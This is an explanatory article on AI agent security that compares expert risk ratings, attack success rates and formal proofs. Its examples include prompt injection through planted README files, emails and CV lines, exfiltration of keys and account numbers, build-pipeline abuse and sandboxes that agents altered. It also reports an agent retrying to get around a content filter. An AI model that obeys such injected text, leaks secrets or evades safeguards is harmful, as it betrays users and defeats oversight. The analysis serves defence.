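# Qualitative Risk Analysis and Formal Security Guarantees for AI Agents

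## AI agents and three kinds of security claim

An AI agent consists of a language model, a set of software tools and a loop in which the model reads content and requests actions on a user's behalf. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer email and operate cloud servers. Agents read text written by strangers and hold permissions that those strangers lack, so an attacker can sometimes use text to make an agent act for the attacker. Security analysts mostly describe this danger through qualitative risk analysis, which rates risks and defences on verbal scales such as "low", "medium" and "high". Other researchers attack agents and count how often the attacks succeed. A few have begun to develop formal guarantees, which are proofs that a precisely stated property holds in every run that falls under a stated model, attacker and set of assumptions.

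### The loop, the tools and the permissions

A language model on its own only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the program that has to surround it, called the harness, using OpenAI's programming agent Codex as the example. The harness combines general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text, the prompt. Software turns the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each index an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens from these, and the software turns them back into text. If that text is an answer to the user, the turn ends. Otherwise it is a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

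A tool definition consists of a name, a description and some parameters. The shell tool in Codex, for example, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The model only produces text that names the tool and the command, and the harness runs the command. Other software can therefore check the request and refuse it before the command runs.

Bolin traces a request to add a diagram to a project's README file. The model outputs a command to print the file, and the file's contents go into the prompt after the user's message. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the contents stay there for the rest of the conversation, unless it grows so long that the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

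An agent's permissions determine what its tool calls can do. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) treats an agent as a language model, a set of tools, an execution environment and the authority available to the agent. An administrator grants some of that authority on purpose. The rest is ambient authority, meaning credentials and permissions that the agent has only because of where it runs. For example, a programming agent may run in a container (an isolated software environment on a server) whose settings hold the keys to a company's cloud storage. Every shell command the agent runs can use those keys, even if the task doesn't need them. Goel, who works at Microsoft, describes how an attacker could plant instructions in a README file that make the agent send such keys out in a web request, even though every component works as intended. In another of Goel's scenarios,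 an in-house assistant runs under company-wide credentials, and an employee asks it for source code that the employee's own account cannot open.

A sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, narrows this authority only for the tools inside it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the shell tool that comes with Codex, while tools that a user adds from outside servers must enforce their own limits. Goel points out that an agent inside a sandbox may still be able to trigger a company's build pipeline, which runs elsewhere with broader privileges that can include production credentials.

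### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text, placed in content an agent reads, that makes the agent act for the text's author instead of the user. David C dates the name to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. In the article's example, a recruiter's program asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

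Older software had a similar weakness and largely got rid of it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written program pastes them into a query, which the database then executes. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such separation to enforce. It predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation treats instructions differently from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, compares prompts with computer memory. An operating system can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, which stops the simplest attempts to run incoming data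 as code, but a prompt has no equivalent marking.

Developers label the parts of a prompt. In the programming interface that Codex uses, every message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and a tool's output arrives as its own type of item. But trusted and untrusted text reach the model in a single stream of tokens. Training can make a model more likely to respect the labels, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have kept finding ways past them.

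David C therefore prefers a comparison with a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. Better training might still fix this, and David C claims only that there is a good chance it never will.

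### Policy, monitor and trusted computing base

If the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, limits on its actions have to be imposed from outside. Computer security had terms for such limits long before language models existed.

A security policy is the set of explicit rules that permit or forbid actions and information flows. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer sets the policy, and text from outside cannot make it more permissive. A forbidden action that the system blocks before it takes effect does not count as a violation, so security depends on which of the model's requests the system carries out.

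The reference monitor decides whether to allow each requested action by checking it against the policy before the action takes effect. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel required that any mechanism implementing the idea be tamper-proof, that it always run so that no request bypasses it (later writers call this complete mediation), and that it be small enough to be analysed and tested completely. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, was too large to meet the last requirement, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The same three requirements now appear in the catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute, which CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces, but none of the catalogue's standard baselines includes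 them.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes hardware, firmware and software. Calling a component "trusted" means that security depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor in an agent's TCB and excludes the model. Some designers let a second language model decide which requests to allow, which adds that model to the TCB. The paper criticizes this because the second model has no precise specification to verify it against.

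### An assistant with an account number

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example small enough to reason about completely. Alice asks her assistant to summarise an email. The assistant looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It has one tool for reading her inbox and another, Fetch, for retrieving web pages, though this task doesn't require any web pages. An attacker could send Alice an email telling the assistant to fetch a page from the attacker's website, with the account number written into the address. If the assistant complied, the request would send the number to that website.

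Suppose a developer adds a defence to this assistant, and Alice wants to know whether her number is now safe. She could get three quite different answers.

A **rating** is an expert's judgement of how well a design protects against attack. Goel rates six defences this way. Sandboxing and human approval of privileged operations get "high" for security, while output filtering gets "low" to "medium". Goel adds that the ratings are qualitative and depend on context. A rating may draw on long experience and may be a good one. But suppose an expert rates a design's protection "high" and Alice's number leaks the following week. The expert can consistently reply that high protection is not perfect protection, or that the rating was not made with Alice's circumstances in mind. Unless the expert has specified beforehand what "high" rules out, no event contradicts the rating, and another expert can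 only disagree with it.

A tester measures an **attack success rate** by sending the assistant *n* emails that each carry an attack and counting the *k* times the number gets out. Goel ran a small experiment of this kind on an agent with OpenAI's model GPT-5.1. In the prompt-injection scenario, the agent leaked secrets in 9 of 10 runs, and in 5 of 10 after Goel added a content filter. In the ambient authority scenario, removing secrets from the environment reduced the count from 10 of 10 to 0 of 10.

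Such a result describes a sample. As a record of the test, it can be refuted only by showing a mistake in the record, such as a leak that the tester failed to notice. If the tester also offers *k*/*n* as an estimate for further attacks, a repetition with a clearly different share counts against it, provided that the new attacks resemble the old ones. This condition matters because an attacker has no reason to write a typical email when an unusual one works better. Goel repeated each scenario ten times because the model's behaviour varies from run to run, so the ten runs sample that variation within one scenario, but not the range of emails that attackers might write.

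One successful attack refutes the claim that no attack works, but no number of failed attacks proves it. Anderson's panel drew this conclusion about "tiger teams", specialists who tested computer systems by trying to break into them. The panel wrote that when a team fails, one can say only that the system's security is unknown. It knew of no team that had failed at the time. Dongol makes the same point about benchmarks of known prompt injections.

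**A theorem.** A theorem about the assistant would have roughly this form:

*For every email e in a class E, and every model behaviour b in a class B: if the assumptions A hold, the account number does not reach the attacker.*

This statement covers all cases. Its proof relies on the monitor and does not require predicting what a language model will do with an arbitrary email, which nobody can do. The attacker in Dongol's model chooses which texts the language model treats as instructions and when it obeys them, and the proof must hold for every such choice. The class *B* is still restricted. In one of the main theorems, each injected instruction leads to a single tool call, and the language model may not use a secret to decide when to obey.

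If one email in *E* got the number out, with the behaviour in *B* and every assumption true, the theorem would be false and its proof would contain an error. Dongol checked the proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each logical step, so such an error is unlikely. A false assumption is a greater risk to Alice. Dongol lists seven assumptions, including that the language model reaches its tools only through the monitor and that showing Alice a reply has no effect the attacker can observe. If her mail program loads any image in a summary, an injected instruction might add an image whose address contains the account number, and the number would leave without any call to Fetch. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to Alice's assistant, because the assistant as built would not correspond to the model. Anderson's panel required a demonstration of that correspondence,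 as well as a proof that the model is secure, before it would certify a system.

The three answers can conflict for the same assistant. An expert may rate it "high" and a tester may record no leaks in a hundred attempts, while an untried email would extract the number. The published work also doesn't supply all three answers for any one product. Goel gives ratings and a small experiment, and states that the paper contains no formal guarantees or proofs. Dongol gives theorems about example agents, which are small litmus tests rather than a sample of complete applications. Which of these claims can today's evidence support for the agents that people actually use?

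## Expert ratings of agent risk

An analyst can rate an agent's risk without a test suite or a mathematical model. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), a manual for US federal agencies, treats risk as a combination of how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do. The guide calls an assessment qualitative if the assessor rates both on non-numerical levels such as "low", "moderate" and "high". A quantitative assessment uses numbers whose meaning and proportions hold outside the assessment, such as probabilities or amounts in pounds. A semi-quantitative assessment uses scales such as 1 to 10, whose values have no fixed meaning outside the assessment. Only a quantitative assessment yields a measurement under the definitions in NIST's *Measurements for Information Security*.

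### From a threat model to a table of ratings

Goel's analysis of cloud-hosted agents shows how an analyst gets from a description of an agent to a rating. It begins with a threat model, which sets out what attackers can do and what still works during an attack. In this model, the agent is benign but fallible, so it tries to do its task but may misread a request or follow planted text. Attackers can write things the agent reads, such as prompts, code repositories and outside data, but they cannot change the agent's code or the servers it runs on, which work as designed. The danger comes from tools with more authority than the task needs, and developers find it hard to reduce that authority without breaking the product. Goel leaves out new attack techniques, bugs in the underlying software, attacks on the model's training and attacks on hardware.

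Within these limits Goel distinguishes six categories of risk, which overlap and often make each other worse:

- Capability–intent mismatch: the agent has tools that go beyond its purpose. A coding agent with shell access can open sensitive files that have nothing to do with the code under review.
- Ambient authority leakage: untrusted content steers tools that carry ambient authority, as when an agent uses its container's cloud keys while it processes a stranger's code.
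- Indirect secret exposure: secrets escape through logs, error messages or stored data, even if the agent's own answer contains none. A failed build can write a log full of keys.
- State persistence and propagation: the agent changes files, databases or settings, and the change outlasts the session. It might create a backdoor account, for example.
- Prompt injection and instruction override: a comment in a repository tells the agent to delete all files, and the agent does so.
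- Composition and chaining: each tool call is harmless, but the sequence does damage. An attacker who controls a file that the agent reads may end up deciding what the agent writes somewhere else.

Three scenarios show how the categories combine, and none requires the attacker to exploit a software bug. In the first, the coding agent follows a planted README and sends out cloud keys. In the second, an attacker hides instructions in the comments of a proposed code change, and a development agent that can start the company's build pipeline reads them. The agent then starts a workflow that puts the code into production without the usual approval, and the workflow's logs may also contain access tokens that the agent can read. In the third, an attacker who takes over one employee's account can ask the in-house assistant, which has company-wide credentials, for anything it can reach.

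Goel then rates six defences on four scales. Policy gating restricts tools according to the agent's identity, the context and the sensitivity of the resource. Output filtering removes secrets from answers and logs, while input validation tries to remove injected instructions before the model reads them. Scoped tokens replace broad company credentials with ones that give access only to what the current user may open.

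| Defence | Security | Autonomy | Usability | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Sandboxing | High | Medium | Medium | Low–medium |
| Policy gating | Medium–high | Medium–high | Medium | Low–medium |
| Output filtering | Low–medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Input validation | Low–medium | High | High | Low |
| Scoped tokens | Medium–high | Medium | Medium | Low–medium |

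"High" is favourable in the first three columns, but in the last it means a long wait. Goel explains the ratings in the text. Human approval catches odd behaviour, but people who approve requests all day stop reading them. Sandboxing limits the damage an agent can do but cannot prevent prompt injection by itself. Output filtering is easy to add to an existing product but misses secrets that leave through changed files or build artefacts. Goel does not define the levels and offers the ratings only as "qualitative and context-dependent", without guarantees.

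### Other rating schemes for agents

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Narajala and Narayan (2025) list nine threats to agents in companies. For example, attackers might poison an agent's long-term memory or overwhelm its human reviewers with trivial alerts. Narajala and Narayan drew the list from the research literature and their own analysis of agent architectures, and a panel of seven researchers and practitioners reviewed it. The paper rates each threat by likelihood, impact and difficulty of detection.

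Narajala and Narayan define their levels, unlike Goel. A likelihood is "high" if the attack exploits common weaknesses, needs little access or knowledge and could perhaps be automated. But two ratings fall outside the scales. The difficulty of detecting a hijacked line of reasoning is "severe", which is a level on the impact scale, and the likelihood that attackers exploit users' trust in an agent is "very high" on a scale that stops at "high". These are probably slips, and they hardly affect the advice. A bigger problem is that seven of the nine threats have a likelihood of "high" or above and none is "low". Unauthorised actions and identity spoofing get the same three ratings, so a security team cannot use the ratings to decide which to tackle first. NIST warned in 2012 that a scale with few levels makes it difficult to prioritise the risks in a report. Narajala and Narayan list quantitative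 risk assessment as future work.

The best-known list of agent risks is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). OWASP says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed. A separate OWASP project scores agent risks numerically with the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), and released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026).

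AIVSS builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor takes the CVSS score of a flaw, *B*, and then rates the agent on ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools, long-term memory and the ability to modify itself. Each factor counts 0, 0.5 or 1, and their sum is *F*. In the version that OWASP published, the final score is

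(*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

where *T* depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw (0.50, 0.97 or 1.00) and *M* on how strong the mitigations are (1.00, 0.83 or 0.67). The idea is that an agent's abilities use up part of the distance between the flaw's own score and the maximum of 10. OWASP mentions a minor flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 that ends up at 7.1, which counts as "high". With the default values of *T* and *M*, a factor sum of 6.5 produces this result. OWASP advises a company in that position to restrict the agent, since fixing the flaw alone would barely reduce the risk.

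### What ratings do well

Experts can rate risks without data, which is useful because data about agents are scarce. Goel's small experiment illustrates that the risks exist but does not estimate how common they are. A company that must decide next week whether its agent may start the build pipeline cannot wait for such an estimate. NIST accepts that the extra rigour of a quantitative assessment sometimes does not justify the time and tools it requires. It also observes that rating risks in words helps analysts explain them to decision-makers.

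An analyst can also find threats that nobody has put into a model. Suppose an engineer proves that nothing run inside an agent's sandbox can reach the production servers. The proof could be correct even if the agent can start a pipeline outside the sandbox that reaches them. Checking the proof wouldn't reveal this, because the pipeline doesn't appear in it. An analyst who goes through Goel's categories and asks what else the agent can set in motion has a good chance of noticing the pipeline. Similarly, an analyst considering indirect secret exposure by Alice's assistant might ask whether it also writes her account number to a log, and who reads that log.

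Every proof about an agent depends on this kind of analysis to decide which attacker the proof is about. If the analyst misjudges what attackers can do, the proof will be about the wrong attacker. Goel's assumptions translate fairly directly into the parts of the theorem about Alice's assistant. The assumption that attackers can write content but not change code describes the class of emails. "Benign but fallible" is a first attempt at describing the class of model behaviours, although a formal definition would have to specify the possible mistakes. "Servers work as designed" becomes one of the theorem's assumptions.

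Some ratings also record facts that anyone with access to the system can check. In OWASP's scheme, an agent scores 1 for autonomy if it carries out actions in production or critical systems without a person's agreement, and 0 if a person always has to agree. NIST recommends defining scores this way and writing down the reasons for each rating, because this makes another assessor more likely to reach the same result.

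### Labels have an order but no distances

The labels in Goel's table form an ordinal scale, which means they can only be ranked. "High" security is better than "medium–high", but by an unknown amount. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, follows a standard classification of scales in which ordinal values can be compared but not added or multiplied. Adding values requires known distances between them, as on a thermometer, and forming ratios also requires a true zero, as with weight.

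Suppose a manager wants the best combination of security and autonomy and scores "low" as 1, "medium–high" as 2.5 and "high" as 3. Policy gating then beats human approval by 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 to 3 + 1 = 4. Another manager believes that "high" security is far better than anything below it and scores "high" as 10. Human approval then wins by 10 + 1 = 11 to 5. Both managers have kept Goel's order of the labels, and the table provides no basis for choosing between their numbers.

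The order of the labels is enough to settle some comparisons. If one defence is at least as good as another in every column and better in at least one, it ranks higher whatever numbers the labels are given. Sandboxing ranks above human approval because the two tie on security and usability, and sandboxing is better on autonomy and latency. A manager who relied on the table would therefore never choose human approval. Goel, however, recommends human approval for high-risk operations and suggests combining it with a sandbox. This makes sense because a sandbox limits what the agent can reach, while a person may notice a strange request for something within reach. The table doesn't show this difference because its security column uses one label for protection against many attacks.

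OWASP recognises the problem in its own scoring system. The AIVSS document warns that the distance from 5 to 6 does not mean the same as that from 9 to 10, tells users never to average scores, and asks them to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equal. Yet the formula adds up ten ratings as if the distances were known. Two otherwise identical agents get the same sum if one acts in production without approval but keeps no memory, and the other needs approval for everything but has a long-term memory. Few engineers would consider them equally dangerous. The 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigations has a similar weakness. Scores before mitigation stop at 10, so a flaw with strong mitigations can score at most 6.7, and "high" begins at 7.0. If the designers had chosen 0.75, the worst such flaws would rate "high". OWASP calls 0.67 a provisional value that the designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it when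 companies report how well their mitigations work.

Researchers in other fields have argued about this for years, mostly over risk matrices. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and harm along the other, and each cell contains a label for the combined risk. Anthony Cox published the most influential criticism in 2008. Krisper retells one of Cox's cases, which applies the matrix from a US military standard to two fuel leaks. The first leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency class. An ounce counts as negligible harm, so the first leak rates "medium", while the second rates "high". But the first leak spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much as the second.

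Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing if the more harmful events are also the rarer ones. Suppose that likelihood and harm both run from 0 to 1, and that a matrix rates an event "low" if both values are below 0.5, "medium" if one is above 0.5, and "high" if both are. Suppose also that likelihood and harm always add up to 0.75. An event with a likelihood of 0.35 and a harm of 0.40 rates "low", and its expected harm is 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14. An event with a likelihood of 0.10 and a harm of 0.65 rates "medium", although its expected harm is only 0.065. Two numbers with a fixed sum have a larger product when they are closer together, so the matrix ranks every pair of a "low" and a "medium" event the wrong way round, whereas random guessing would get half of these pairs right on average.

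A defender of risk matrices can answer both cases. The fuel example depends on the top frequency class having no upper limit. Adding a class for events that happen many times a day would separate the two leaks, though any finite set of classes will still group some very different risks together. The coin-toss result requires likelihood and harm to move in opposite directions. If frequent events are also more harmful, the matrix ranks them correctly. Nobody has the data to say which pattern agent risks follow, but a pattern of frequent small leaks and rare disasters seems plausible.

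Krisper's alternative, in which assessors replace labels with ranges and probability distributions and combine them by simulation, has problems too. For most agents, those probabilities would be experts' guesses, and NIST cautions that hiding subjective judgements in a calculation removes much of its rigour. Krisper also admits that omitting a factor spoils a quantitative assessment as easily as a qualitative one. On balance, these replies justify using a matrix to sort risks and start a discussion. They don't bring a rating closer to a guarantee, because even with a perfect ranking, Alice would only know which of her risks is worst.

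### Two defences that each stop 90% of attacks

Goel points out that no single defence covers all the risks and suggests pairing them, for example input validation with policy gating. The table rates input validation "low–medium" and policy gating "medium–high" for security, but gives no method for combining the two ratings into one for the pair. More precise ratings wouldn't provide that method.

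Suppose each of two defences stops 90% of 1,000 attack emails. Each then misses 100, and an email succeeds only if both defences miss it. If they miss none of the same emails, no attack gets through. If they miss the same 100, 10% get through and the second defence adds nothing. If they fail independently, each misses a tenth of what the other misses, so 10 emails, or 1%, get through. In general, if neither defence changes how the other works, two defences with miss rates *p* and *q* let through a share of attacks between max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*). That share equals *p* × *q* only if the defences fail independently.

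Rating or measuring the two defences separately cannot establish whether they fail independently. Two filters trained on the same collection of known attacks will probably miss many of the same emails. A sandbox and a human reviewer have less similar reasons for failing, which is a reason to combine them, but it doesn't show how often both will fail together. Even if only one of the 1,000 emails gets past both defences, an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly.

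Risk ratings are no easier to combine than defence ratings. Analysts often take the worst single risk as an upper limit for the whole system. NIST warns that the overall risk can exceed this limit when several risks materialise together or the same one keeps recurring. Goel's category of composition and chaining describes the extreme case, in which a sequence of individually harmless steps is harmful.

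### The missing condition

When an analyst writes that a rating depends on context, the rating becomes a conditional statement with its condition left out. "Sandboxing gives high security" then means that it does so under some condition the reader has to guess. If Alice's number leaks, an expert can explain the leak away by saying the condition did not hold. Nobody can check the claim for all contexts either, because the analyst has not said which ones it covers.

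The condition can make a large difference. At a security conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the company Pillar Security, who contributes to OWASP, said that sandboxes, allow-lists and manual review had worked when the operator was a person but can all fail when the operator is an agent (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). An allow-list names the commands that may run without further approval, and in some attacks it helped the attacker because the commands the attacker needed were already on it. In other cases the agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox. Fogel's examples don't refute Goel's "high" rating for sandboxing, because Goel may not have had in mind a sandbox whose limits the agent can change.

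In a smaller example, the table in Goel's paper rates the latency of input validation "low", but in the accompanying experiment a filter for injected instructions added more than 3,200 seconds because the agent kept retrying to get around the filtered content. The rating and the measurement can both be correct, since the filter may run quickly and still slow the agent down. A reader who planned a product from the table alone would underestimate this delay.

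An analyst can improve a rating such as "high security" by replacing it with a claim that states its conditions. For example, the analyst could write that if the sandbox blocks every outgoing connection except those to two named servers, and the agent cannot change the sandbox's settings, then no file from the container reaches any other server. An engineer could try to prove this claim, and a single file from the container on a third server would refute it, provided that the settings were as described. The claim is much weaker than "high security" seems to be, because it doesn't cover what the two named servers do with the files they receive.

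### How far raters agree

NIST expected experts to reach significantly different results unless every level had a clear definition or good examples. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for CVSS, where the definitions are detailed. An assessor rates a flaw on eight metrics, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over the network and whether the attack requires the victim to do something. A formula turns the ratings into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into a band from "none" to "critical".

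Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, interviewed three experienced assessors, ran a pilot survey with 18 more and then surveyed 196 people who use CVSS version 3.1. Each person rated only four vulnerabilities, to avoid fatigue. The participants disagreed especially about three metrics, even for very common flaws such as out-of-bounds writes and cross-site scripting, the top two entries in a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. The disagreement depended more on the metrics than on the raters' work experience or their knowledge of the CVSS documents, which 30% of them had never read.

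Nine months later, 59 volunteers from the same group rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave different severities. Since each person had rated several vulnerabilities, the share of individual ratings that changed may well be lower. Wunder and colleagues had also picked vulnerabilities and metrics on which they expected disagreement, so their figures probably overstate how inconsistent everyday scoring is. But they concentrated on metrics that depend little on how a company installs its software, which makes missing context a weak explanation for the disagreement. Of the raters, 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, and 80% still found it useful.

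Wunder and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that also found inconsistent ratings. Holm and Afridi asked 384 participants to rate flaws from the US government's vulnerability database using an older version of CVSS, and 38% of the ratings differed in severity from the official ones. Allodi and colleagues asked 73 people to rate 30 vulnerabilities. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, whose scores also varied widely. Allodi's team left out the Scope metric because even the specialists responsible for CVSS disagreed about how to rate it.

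None of these people rated an AI agent, and OWASP's AIVSS uses CVSS 4.0, which replaces Scope with separate ratings for the flawed system and the systems connected to it. Assessors may agree more often about those. But assessors using AIVSS must make ten further judgements, and a small difference in one of them can change the rating. With a factor sum of 6.5, the earlier flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 gets an AIVSS score of 7.1, which is "high". If a second assessor gives one factor 0 instead of 0.5, the sum drops to 6.0 and the score to 6.7, which is "medium".

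Researchers who classify the literature face the same difficulty. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of the agent they concern and by how long an attack takes. One author did all the sorting, and Chu lists the lack of a check against a second coder as a limitation.

### Attacks that nobody listed

Even when experts agree on a rating, they may all have overlooked the same attack. Goel assumes a benign model and excludes attacks on its training, so the ratings don't cover a model that someone has tampered with. Readers at least know about that exclusion, but they can't tell from the table which threats the analyst never thought of. NIST counts undiscovered vulnerabilities among the unavoidable uncertainties of any assessment.

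Experiments with STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat from spoofing to elevation of privilege, give some evidence of how much analysts overlook. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) is a case study from the car industry in which one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards a shorter list. The STRIDE team listed 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. The researchers confirmed 12 of the STRIDE team's threats and all 13 of the eSTRIDE team's as correct. Most of the STRIDE team's other entries were too vague to judge. The confirmed threats included eight of high priority. The eSTRIDE team found all eight, while the STRIDE team missed four of them despite its longer list. Only one team used each method, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the people. It also does not show how many threats both teams missed.

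The threats that analysts miss are hard to count, because counting them requires a complete list of threats, and analysts have to compile that list too. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), the researchers compiled their reference list from the material of an earlier experiment. They used it to judge the threats participants reported, but did not count the ones participants overlooked.

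Analysts who draw their lists from published research also miss what that research has not covered. Seven of the 28 cells in Chu's grid contain no published defence, although researchers have documented attacks in three of those seven. Chu made 144 assignments of papers to cells, and only 9 were to the cells for slow or delayed attacks on groups of cooperating agents, their suppliers and their oversight, where Chu considers the threats most severe. The severity is again one person's judgement, and the survey mostly leaves out conference talks and companies' security notices, which may well include some of the missing attacks and defences.

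As a partial remedy, NIST suggests doing the analysis twice from different starting points. An analyst might start with the attackers and what they want, then start over with Alice's account number and every route by which it could leak. The second pass often finds something the first missed, but the analyst has no way to know when to stop. A theorem about Alice's assistant would cover emails that nobody has imagined, but it would cover the image that her mail program loads only if somebody thought to include it in the proof.

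## Experiments that measure attack success

Testers can find some of the attack routes that analysts overlook, because a running agent includes details that nobody wrote into a threat model. How much we can infer about other attacks from the testers' success rate depends on how many attacks they tried and who chose them.

### Eighty runs of a small agent

In the GPT-5.1 experiment, Goel gave the agent five tools, which let it read files, write files, run shell commands, send web requests and start a build pipeline. Goel chose a defence for each of four scenarios and ran each scenario ten times without its defence and ten times with it. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by using a privileged tool it didn't need.

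| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs without | Unsafe runs with | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability–intent mismatch | List of permitted tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.09 |
| Prompt injection | Content filter | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Ambient authority leakage | Secrets removed from environment | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.00001 |
| Composition and chaining | Policy check on pipeline scripts | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.00001 |

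The last column applies Fisher's exact test (two-sided) to Goel's counts. It gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the defence had no effect. For the last two defences, chance is not a plausible explanation. The evidence for the content filter is much weaker. Fourteen of the twenty prompt-injection runs were unsafe, nine without the filter and five with it, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time. Goel describes the change as a 44% relative reduction, but the filter may have had no effect.

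Ten clean runs also do not establish a rate of zero. If a defended agent misbehaves with probability *r* on each run, the probability of ten clean runs is (1 − *r*)^10, which stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 26%. The ten runs therefore exclude only true rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

Goel removed the secrets from the agent's environment, and a shell command cannot read a key that isn't there. For ambient authority, this is a better argument than the count. An engineer can accept it without any runs, although a run might reveal a forgotten copy of the key.

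The 3,218.6 seconds that the content filter added are hard to compare with the "low" latency of input validation in the ratings table. Treating the filter as input validation is a natural interpretation, since both are supposed to catch injected instructions before the model acts on them. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the figure is a total for the ten runs, which would be about five minutes per run, or an average of almost 54 minutes per run.

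### How many clean runs are enough

To show with 95% confidence that an attack's success rate is below *r*, a tester needs *n* runs with no successes, where (1 − *r*)^*n* is at most 0.05, so *n* is roughly 3/*r*. A bound of 1% requires 299 runs with no successes, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

An attacker who keeps trying may succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, at least one of *m* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*. For a rate of 1% per attempt, this probability is about 63% over 100 attempts.

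In practice, attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which the security firm Gray Swan tested strong attacks on an Anthropic model. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The likely explanation is that some targets fail quickly while others resist almost everything, so the average rises more slowly than the formula predicts. A user whose agent is one of the weak targets faces a higher risk than the average suggests.

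Dependence between runs also makes a test with no successful attacks less informative. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of the automatic safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the firm had only 72 independent observations, and the bound would be 4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

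The firm may have counted correctly despite Rehberger's result, because a confidence bound applies to future attacks only if they come from the same source as the tested ones. Suppose an attacker could send Alice's assistant a million different emails, and exactly one of them would extract her account number. A tester who tries 3,000 of them at random has a 99.7% chance of missing that one, and will correctly conclude that fewer than 0.1% of the emails work. An attacker who finds it can succeed every time. Alice therefore needs to know whether anyone will find it, and the bound on the share of emails that work doesn't measure that.

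### AgentDojo as a fixed test

Researchers often test new defences against prompt injection on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four environments: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. In each case, the attacker's text is somewhere the agent will read. After the run, a program checks the simulated bank or mailbox to determine whether the agent did the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

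In 2024, models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks against the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% after the researchers added a detector for injected text. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weak models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they followed the injected instructions.

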